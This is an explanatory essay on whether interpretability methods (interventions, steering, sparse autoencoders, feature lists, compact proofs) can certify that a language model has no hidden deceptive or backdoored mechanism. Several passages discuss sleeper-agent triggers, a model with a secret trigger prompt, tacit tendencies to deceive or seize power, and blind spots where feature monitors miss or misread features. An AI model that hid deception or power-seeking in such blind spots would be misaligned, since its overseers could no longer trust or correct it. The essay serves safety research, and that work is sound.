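The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to write out every intermediate state. Just after the model had processed a state, they flipped the hidden bit inside the model without changing the written text. To do this, they computed the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values and added the part of that difference that lay within 16 chosen directions.

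If the model computes from this internal value, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to the *edited* state. The next hidden bit matched this prediction in 80% of tests under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules. When edits were restricted to 16 random directions, or to directions outside the chosen 16, it matched in about 2% of tests.

The edit might just have pushed the model towards a particular answer, so the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move. The model's answer changed to fit the new move. The researchers also copied in an activation from a real run where the next state conflicted with the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under the quaternion rules and 90% under the dihedral rules.

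These results support the claim that the model itself uses the state. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave agreement of 93% and 94%. Agreement stayed at chance in versions of both models that had learned to give only the final answer, although researchers could read the written bit perfectly from their activations. Reading a value from a model's activations therefore does not show that the model uses it.

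Even this evidence has limits. When Qwen wrote the intermediate states itself instead of receiving them, agreement under the quaternion rules fell to 66%, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set in advance. The task is also artificial, and the training taught the model to track the state in writing. Nobody has an update rule to test against for something like deception.

The experiment also didn't rule out other routes. Under the quaternion rules, cutting one attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the dihedral rules, cutting any single connection removed at most 24%, and cutting four together removed 69%. The computation that uses a state can therefore be spread across several connections even when the state itself is compact.

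### Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works the same way. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated it. They tried to restore the right answer with a *function vector*, which they made by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads over 45 prompts with correct examples.

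If the steering vector recreates the state that a model reaches on a correct prompt, then copying the activation from a correct prompt into the same layer should also work, and the vector should still work when shrunk to the size of the natural difference between the two activations. Both predictions failed. The table shows the gain in the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the gain from copying the correct activations into every remaining layer.

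| Intervention at the last token of the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations copied into every remaining layer | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation copied into one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| *Full size as a multiple of the median natural change* | *77* | *26* |

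The steering vectors worked only when they were 77 and 26 times the size of the natural change. A vector that large might have a similar effect in any direction, so the researchers tried other vectors of the same length. In Llama, none of these scored above 0.09, which supports the claim that the original vector's direction influences the output. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task scored 0.67, higher than the correct vector, and a random vector scored 0.18. Direction therefore made some difference in Qwen, but the effect wasn't specific to the correct vector.

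Steering gave a similar result in the state-tracking task. A steering vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases under the quaternion rules, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions where the researchers had found the state. Someone who looked only at the answers might have thought the two interventions did the same thing.

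The experiment with worked examples covers only one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. They also changed activations only at the last token, so they may have missed a natural state spread across other tokens or layers. The results show that steering can succeed without recreating a state the model naturally reaches, but they don't show that steering never recreates one.

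### Editing facts and behaviours in the wrong place

Earlier work raised the same problem for edits to weights. Researchers had used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They added noise to the word "Paris" in "Paris is located in" so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer came back. It seemed natural to edit the fact where tracing had found it.

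Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with the success of edits for 652 facts in the model GPT-J. At the layer where researchers usually made edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well at almost every layer, regardless of where tracing located the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights had stored the fact.

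The problem might lie with causal tracing, and a better way of finding locations might fix it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested a case where the evidence for a location looked good. A simple classifier had picked out the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads most closely linked to truthful answers. With ordinary steering vectors, intervening on those heads worked better than intervening on random heads.

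Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets now often did as well as the chosen 16, and about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time, and five of them were each just as effective alone. Five different heads can hardly each be the only place where truthfulness is located. Training can add a behaviour that was not in those heads before, so a successful edit does not show that the behaviour was already there.

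### Pathways the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how an intervention can succeed in a place the model doesn't use. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would change the answer if it were 1.

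Replacing B's whole activation, (−1, 0), with A's, (1, 0), has no effect on the answer. But suppose an experimenter patches only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The components along v are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1 and the answer changes, through a pathway that neither prompt normally activates.

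Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a real model, in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They also showed that some weight edits can work in the same way, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in places where tracing hadn't found them. They didn't reject patching altogether. For the same task, they found another direction that did carry the relevant information, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

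In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical examples of the illusion to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

Later work supports part of the reply. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if a change in activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. In the example with two numbers, if the answer moves by as much as the second number does, the diagonal patch has an effect of +1, a patch along the other diagonal has an effect of −1, and the whole swap has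 an effect of 0.

Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains a direction in the model's activations to change the output in a desired way, and its usual training objective rewards larger effects. On one benchmark, its median score was two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training aimed for the effect the network itself produces. Training had therefore caused much of the problem, as Wu and colleagues suspected. But the result also supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a large effect doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

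*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes activating hidden pathways. To measure how often interventions depend on such pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off revealed which interventions had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search came mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range.

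The results for unmodified models are more encouraging for people who rely on interventions. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% in one grammar task, but only when the researchers kept the search from using the directions that carried the real signal. Their check was much less reliable for planted pathways that kept each individual neuron within its normal range, so the low figures rule out only pathways that push individual neurons outside that range.

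### Behaviour that returns after ablation

A mechanism that a model uses for a behaviour may not be the only one. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a well-known case in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally contribute most to producing the right name. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as a difference in logits, averaged 2.57. Removing the three heads lowered it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Someone who looked only at this drop might conclude that the three heads account for about a tenth of the behaviour.

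Studying the intact model more closely may not reveal the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component on every measure taken from one component at a time. Their method first removes the three main heads, then looks for heads whose removal now matters more. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

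But the method requires researchers to know which heads to remove first. They would need another search to find backups that appear only after they remove some other combination, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible combinations. Experiments like these also replace a removed part with one chosen value, such as zero, whereas a proof would have to allow for the worst value.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain the compensation differently in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 1. Removing the first neuron also removes that response, so the score falls by only 2. The later neuron has only stopped subtracting, though it looks as if it is making up for the loss of the first.

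To test this, they varied the strength of a signal instead of only deleting it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and measured the contribution E of later components to the answer:

E(λ) = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The constant a is the component's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the signal. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should give a flat line followed by a rise. The researchers found roughly straight lines. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

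Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the circuit for the "Mary" task. Seven fit the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal. This conflicts with Gong and colleagues' account of dormant backups. The disagreement matters to a certifier because researchers could look for standing opposition in the intact model, and its strength correlated fairly well with a quantity that Ahmad and colleagues computed from the weights alone. On either account, a small loss after ablation doesn't mean that the removed part was unimportant.

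Models can also recover from steering while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic as it wrote. In 3.8% of cases, the model broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. The researchers identified 26 internal features linked to this behaviour, but ablating all of them reduced the rate of repeated attempts by only 25%.

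### The case for intervening

Despite these limits, intervening on a model can establish influence that passive observation can't. Activations that perfectly predict refusal might cause it, or an earlier computation might cause both. If an experimenter changes only those activations and refusal changes too, the activations must have some influence on it. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart by holding a magnet near them.

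Researchers can also require much more of an intervention than a change in the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a method in which researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be running and match each of its variables to part of the activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the network, and check whether both give the same output. An explanation could fail this test in many ways, so passing it is evidence for the explanation. The state-tracking experiment used similar reasoning, because the rules of the task predicted a different result for each edit and each next move.

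Researchers found most of the failures described above by intervening, which counts in the method's favour. Wang and Veitch discredited a proposed location by editing other heads, and Gong and colleagues found the backups by removing more of the model. A claim about one mechanism can become quite secure if it survives enough tests like these.

For some purposes, it is enough to show that a model's behaviour can be changed. For example, a developer who steers a model during a pre-release assessment may only want to know whether its test results change. But to certify that no other mechanism can produce a behaviour, researchers would need to know what else the model contains, which they can't learn from an experiment on one mechanism.

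## Attempts to list everything a model represents

One way to find out what else a model contains is to list everything it represents and check the whole list. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called this the most promising path they could see to showing that a network won't behave in certain harmful ways. They wanted "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", where the units are features.

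Chris Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that developers would like to claim that "a model will never lie", but machine learning normally measures average performance over some set of inputs. If researchers had a complete set of features, they might be able to go through them one by one and so, in some sense, cover all of the model's behaviour. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

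The plan is now known as enumerative safety. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used the name in August 2023 in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and credited the name to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. A month later, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described the plan as an ambitious dream in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and traced it to Elhage and colleagues.

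A certifier might hope to find no entry for deception on the list. Elhage and colleagues warn against this hope, because a model that understands the world has to represent bad behaviour too. A model that can summarise *Othello* must represent Iago's lying. What a certifier needs is a claim about how such features connect to the rest of the model:

∀f ∈ F: if f represents deception, f takes no part in circuits X, Y and Z

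F is the set of all the model's features, and X, Y and Z are circuits in which deception would be dangerous, such as those that determine what the model tells its user about its work. The claim requires that F is complete, that each feature is labelled correctly, and that we know which circuits matter.

In 2024, Anthropic found features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on that work, does not treat the existence of these features as a reason to think the model more dangerous. It recommends studying when they activate and which circuits they are part of.

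### Five features in two dimensions

A researcher can't get a full list of a model's features by going through its neurons, because a network can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

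The directions, numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, each have length 1 and are 72 degrees from the next. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, minus 0.31, with any negative result replaced by zero. If only feature 1 is present, the dot products are 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the others, so only feature 1 gives a reading above zero. The method fails if features 1 and 3 are present together.

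| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two directions add up to a vector that points towards feature 2, which is absent. A monitor for feature 2 would raise a false alarm, and a monitor for feature 1 would fail to detect that feature.

A network can tolerate such mistakes if they are rare. Nanda's *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* gives the probabilities for two independent features that are each present with probability p. Exactly one is present with probability about 2p, and both are present with probability p². If p is one in a thousand, exactly one appears in about one case in 500, and both appear in one case in a million. Nanda argues that real models must do something similar. GPT-2 small can tell 50,000 tokens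 apart although it represents each one with only 768 numbers.

A space with hundreds of dimensions can contain vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. So a model's size gives no useful upper limit on how many things it represents, and researchers have to find the directions before they can check them.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, it takes an activation x and computes

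c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, each c is how strongly that feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. M contains the features as its rows, and b is a list of adjustable thresholds. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. This should make it possible to explain a model's output in terms of a few features. The post *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives the example of a model that wrote "prince" because its activation was 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young. People or other language models, not the autoencoder, add these names later by looking at the passages on which each feature is active.

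The method works well when the answer is known. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), made artificial activations from directions they had chosen. The autoencoder recovered almost all of these directions, even when its list was up to eight times too long. With a real model, nobody has the true list to compare against, and the results on a small language model were less clear. Lists of different lengths often contained quite different features, though one of the researchers later suspected that they hadn't trained those autoencoders for long enough.

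In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and produced lists of between 512 and 131,072 features. These included features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. They also compared two separately trained transformers. The median correlation between a feature in one and its closest match in the other was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is good evidence that the features aren't just accidents of one training run, but it doesn't show that either list is complete.

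### What the lists leave out

Anthropic's longest list for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. About 65% of these never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They thought the full number of features might be orders of magnitude larger.

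Longer lists would presumably include more boroughs, but the training objective favours common features over rare ones. The autoencoder is trained to keep its average error low, and a feature that appears once in ten million tokens hardly affects that average. Adding another common pattern to the list reduces the error more. A feature that never appears in the autoencoder's training text can't be listed at all.

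The list of a model's parts comes from its activations on a sample of prompts, so it may miss parts that only other prompts would activate. This is a serious problem for a certifier who relies on claims about parts to avoid having to predict users' prompts. If researchers had studied the sleeper-agent model using only prompts dated 2023, they might have found no feature for inserting vulnerabilities. Elhage and colleagues saw the need for accounts of a model that also hold on unusual inputs, and doubted that understanding it on narrow sets of inputs would provide them.

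Researchers can measure part of what a list omits by running the model on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activation x. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and found that running GPT-4 on the reconstructions reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

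The penalty on active features causes some of this error. Suppose an activation contains a single feature at strength 2, and α is 1. The autoencoder's estimate of that strength, c, is the value that minimises (2 − c)² + c, which is 1.5. The estimate is a quarter too low even though the autoencoder has found the right direction. Newer designs avoid this penalty, but they still leave some of the activation unexplained.

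The missing part can matter in practice. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse on practical tasks than simple probes, which are small classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. One task was to recognise harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. Probes trained on the original activations did nearly perfectly, but probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmfulness, which a safety check would need.

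### Lists that change with the autoencoder

When Bricken and colleagues lengthened their list from 512 features to 4,096, the single feature for base64 became three. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more base64 features. The researchers call this feature splitting, and they suggest that there is an ideal list which shorter lists summarise. If so, the lists might differ only in how much detail they give.

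Later work weakens the comparison with maps. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that some features in longer lists carried information that shorter lists lacked, so the shorter lists were incomplete as well as coarse. They also broke features down further, and found that one for Einstein was roughly a sum of features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Lengthening a list therefore doesn't necessarily bring it closer to a model's basic units.

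Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features. A list could contain those six features, or it could contain the nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". The longer list would reduce the number of features active at once, but it would hide how the model combines colour with shape. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one feature for every activation it was trained on, and would reconstruct them all without explaining anything.

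Lists of the same length can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting values. Only about 30% of the features were shared. More training doesn't automatically solve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder can function well even if its features aren't reproducible. Two careful laboratories could therefore examine the same model and approve largely different lists, even if each had checked every entry on its own list.

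### Labels that don't match the features

Nobody can label 12 million features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4 read five passages on which a feature was strongly active and proposed a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. These are the scores for the first five features in one list.

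| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The descriptions were better than those for individual neurons, but anyone relying on them would often be wrong about when a feature was active. Models write better descriptions now than in 2023, but a description based on a feature's strongest activations can still be misleading about its weaker ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to God.

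A high average score isn't strong evidence that the features matter to the model. Researchers have trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and obtained scores similar to those for trained transformers. But when Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their transformer, they couldn't make sense of most of the resulting features, apart from those for single tokens. The two results are compatible if people can see a difference that automatic scores don't measure. In that case, a certifier can't rely on the automatic scores, and people can inspect only a small sample of the features.

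AI systems could in principle inspect every feature more carefully. At one minute per feature, one reader working continuously would need about 65 years to inspect 34 million features, while 10,000 AI agents could finish in under three days. Olah foresaw this possibility and worried that an AI auditor might be untrustworthy in the same way as the model it audits.

### Danger that comes from combinations

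A complete and correctly labelled list could still fail to show which models are dangerous, because harmless parts can combine to do harm. Segerie adds that a feature responding to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably draws on features for the date, the place and the user's needs. A developer could hardly remove these features without making the model less useful.

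This objection defeats a plan that marks each feature as safe or dangerous. It is weaker against Elhage and colleagues' version, in which the certifier examines which circuits the features join. But that version requires far more work, because twelve million features form about 70 trillion pairs, and a circuit may involve dozens of features. The certifier also has to know which circuits would be dangerous before checking that no deception feature joins them.

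Autoencoders list a model's features but don't summarise how those features interact, so researchers have to work out the circuits separately. Even well-studied circuits explain only a little of a model's behaviour. Segerie points out that the well-known analysis of GPT-2 small explains why the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" in a particular kind of sentence, but not why those two names are candidates in the first place.

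### Concepts that are not directions

The plan also assumes that everything important in a model appears as a feature. Much evidence supports the weaker claim that models represent many concepts as directions. But enumerative safety depends on the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that a model's computation consists entirely of directions with understandable meanings. Finding millions of such directions doesn't confirm this hypothesis, because other parts of the computation may take a different form.

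Some directions may have no meaning that a person could recognise from the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which matches nothing in the program's input and can be understood only by understanding the program. A model's activations could contain similar variables, and a labeller who looked only at the passages where they were active would probably label them wrongly or not at all.

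Other concepts may have no direction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representation, where some part of a system stands for a thing, from tacit representation, where the system only behaves as though it had the information. A bacterium behaves in ways that spread its genes without containing any representation of that goal. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may choose move A over move B because the search found better outcomes for A. The program stores its choice, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

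A tendency to deceive could be tacit in the same way. Segerie quotes an argument by Evan Hubinger, whose distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency describes the same gap. Hubinger argues that a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power doesn't need a plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for being lost in a jungle. The model might still seize power if an opportunity arose, but until then an autoencoder would find no such plan in its activations.

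We don't know how much of a language model works like this. Language models represent many things explicitly, and a model that schemes over a long conversation would presumably have to keep track of what it had told the user. A search for features could therefore catch some deception. The strong hypothesis matters only to someone who wants to conclude that there is no deception because the search found no suspicious features.

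### How much of a model must be understood

Since no list is likely to be perfect, Nanda has asked whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. The answer depends on what the percentage measures. It could measure how much of the model's performance remains when reconstructions replace its activations. By this measure, an explanation of model B, the one with the secret prompt, could leave out the dangerous unit and still score 100% on any realistic test. Counting features is no safer, because an explanation that covered 99.99% of 34 million features would still leave out 3,400.

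One reply is that researchers needn't understand what the autoencoder missed if they can delete it. A developer could run the model on x̂ instead of x, so that the missing part would no longer affect the output. The developer would then need to know whether users could accept a somewhat worse model, which is much easier to determine than whether the missing part was dangerous.

Replacing a model's activations would greatly reduce its performance at present, judging by GPT-4's loss when they were replaced at only one layer. Errors would accumulate if the developer replaced them at every layer. Competitors who released their whole models would have a commercial advantage, although a hospital or a power company might accept a weaker model in exchange for stronger assurance.

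Deletion also fixes only the problem of missing entries. The features that remain could have wrong labels or form dangerous combinations, and a hidden mechanism might send its signal through an unusual mixture of ordinary features, which the reconstruction would preserve. The deleted part might also have helped keep the model safe, for example by contributing to its refusals. The developer would have to assess the reduced model as a new model.

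### Families of features

Olah hopes that researchers won't have to understand features one at a time. A database with millions of entries can be easy to understand if the entries follow a pattern, and neural networks seem to have patterns too. Vision models contain families of curve detectors that differ only in the orientation of the curve. Some neurons in language models also seem to form a family, each responding to a particular token in a particular language. In one list of features, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

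Grouping features into families could greatly shorten the work. If 1,000 tokens and 50 contexts produce 50,000 features, a researcher could describe them all with 1,050 entries and one rule for combining them. Olah also expects related features to connect more strongly to one another than to unrelated ones, so researchers might be able to find the families in the weights once they have overcome superposition.

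A certificate can rely on the rule only if it holds for every feature in the family. If 49,999 features follow it and one also triggers a hidden behaviour, the rule still summarises the family very well, but it is false as a claim about every feature. Finding the exception would require checking each feature against the rule. This is still easier than understanding 50,000 unrelated features, because the checker knows what each one should do and could automate the comparison.

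Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the whole programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They regard large models as complex systems, like brains or the weather, and doubt that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model through its smallest parts in a way a person can grasp. They would rather start with patterns across the whole model and work downwards. The blogger l3ragio cites their essay in *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?* and adds that decades of research haven't produced a comparably ambitious, full decomposition of any biological nervous system.

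The comparison with brains is limited. Segerie accepts that researchers can record every activation in a model, run it as slowly as they like and repeat an experiment with one thing changed, none of which is possible with a brain. A certificate also needs an account that someone can check, even if it is much longer than a person could hold in mind. Still, the essay's doubt about complete explanations fits the evidence from autoencoders, which have become very large but still don't capture everything a model represents.

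### Where the search for complete lists stands

Many researchers have turned to more modest aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its 2025 results. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. A probe looks for one thing the researcher already has in mind, so this approach gives up trying to catch dangers that nobody has thought of. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the shift from ambitious understanding to measuring progress on safety-relevant tasks. A method can do well on such tasks without explaining anything about the model.

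Work on complete decompositions continues, partly by other means. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count high reconstruction error and the assumption that concepts are directions among the limitations of current methods. One alternative is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's weights θ as a sum of components:

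θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Training optimises for simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. The components have to add up to the original weights, so no mechanism can be left out, whereas an autoencoder can miss a rare feature. But researchers use a sample of inputs to decide how to divide the weights, so a mechanism that is inactive on the whole sample may end up inside another component. The 2025 experiments used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

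Another option is to train models that are easier to take apart. Bricken and colleagues tried making activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, but gave up because the neurons still had mixed meanings. To explain why, they describe a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. The model has to predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and its loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

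Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the weights sparse instead, forcing most of them to be zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, they found circuits small enough to draw and explain in full. They confirmed each circuit by removing the rest of the model and checking that what remained could still do the task. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not yet found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

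## Proofs that cover every input

If researchers can fully explain a circuit, they may also be able to prove things about it. A proof can cover inputs nobody has tried, because it is based on the network's weights rather than a sample of its behaviour. Running a network on every possible input also counts as a proof, but a language model has far too many inputs for that. Understanding how the network works can make a proof much shorter.

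### Models with an exact worst case

For some simple models, a short calculation finds the worst case exactly. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that people already regard as safe, such as a credit-scoring formula that lenders have used for decades. They look for the input on which the two differ most:

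max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in S

D measures the difference between two outputs. S is the range of inputs to certify. It should contain every input the model could conceivably receive, including one from a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, and all inputs that reach the same endpoint, or leaf, get the same output. If f has 20 leaves and f₀ has 10, at most 200 pairs of leaves can share an input. So 200 comparisons are enough to find the largest difference between the two trees' outputs over all inputs, even if there are infinitely many inputs.

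Linear and additive models add up a separate score for each feature of the input. With ten features that can each take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ possible inputs. But if the features vary independently, the largest total is the sum of each feature's largest score, and finding it takes only 1,000 evaluations.

If the largest difference is small, the new model stays close to the trusted one on every input in S. If it is large, someone should investigate, though the new model may have learned a useful pattern that the old one didn't. These exact methods don't extend to neural networks, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

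### A transformer that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for short proofs about transformers. They trained 151 models, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the researchers could try them all and compare what they had proved with how the models actually behaved.

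Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and the researchers worked out how it finds the answer. The head takes a weighted average of information from the four positions, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. It then copies the result into the output, where the largest number usually gets the highest score. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

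Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any such model never gives a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for the specific model. The second part is much longer, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The cubic proof, whose length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, needs fewer cases because the head computes an average. For example, apart from small effects of position, the head's result for (10, 20, 50, 30) lies between its results for (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). If the model answers 50 on all the simpler inputs of this kind, it must also answer 50 on the original. The researchers allowed for position by assuming the worst possible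 order.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking even every combination of three numbers. They rely on the researchers' finding that the weight a number gets hardly depends on the last number in the input, and they use the worst case for anything no longer calculated exactly.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Inputs without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 0.9992 | 13,000 |
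| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.9531 | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 | 5 million |

These figures are averages over the 151 models. The models actually get the 13,000 inputs in the first row wrong. They therefore answer about 773,000 of the 787,000 inputs in the second row correctly, but the cubic proof is too coarse to show this. Its advantage is that it is about four million times shorter than brute force.

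The theorems give a lower bound on average accuracy, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input. If N inputs are equally likely, an accuracy of at least b allows up to (1 − b)N errors. To rule out every error, b must be greater than 1 − 1/N, which here is about 0.99999994. A model that failed on a single secret sequence of four numbers, as model B does on its secret prompt, could satisfy any weaker bound.

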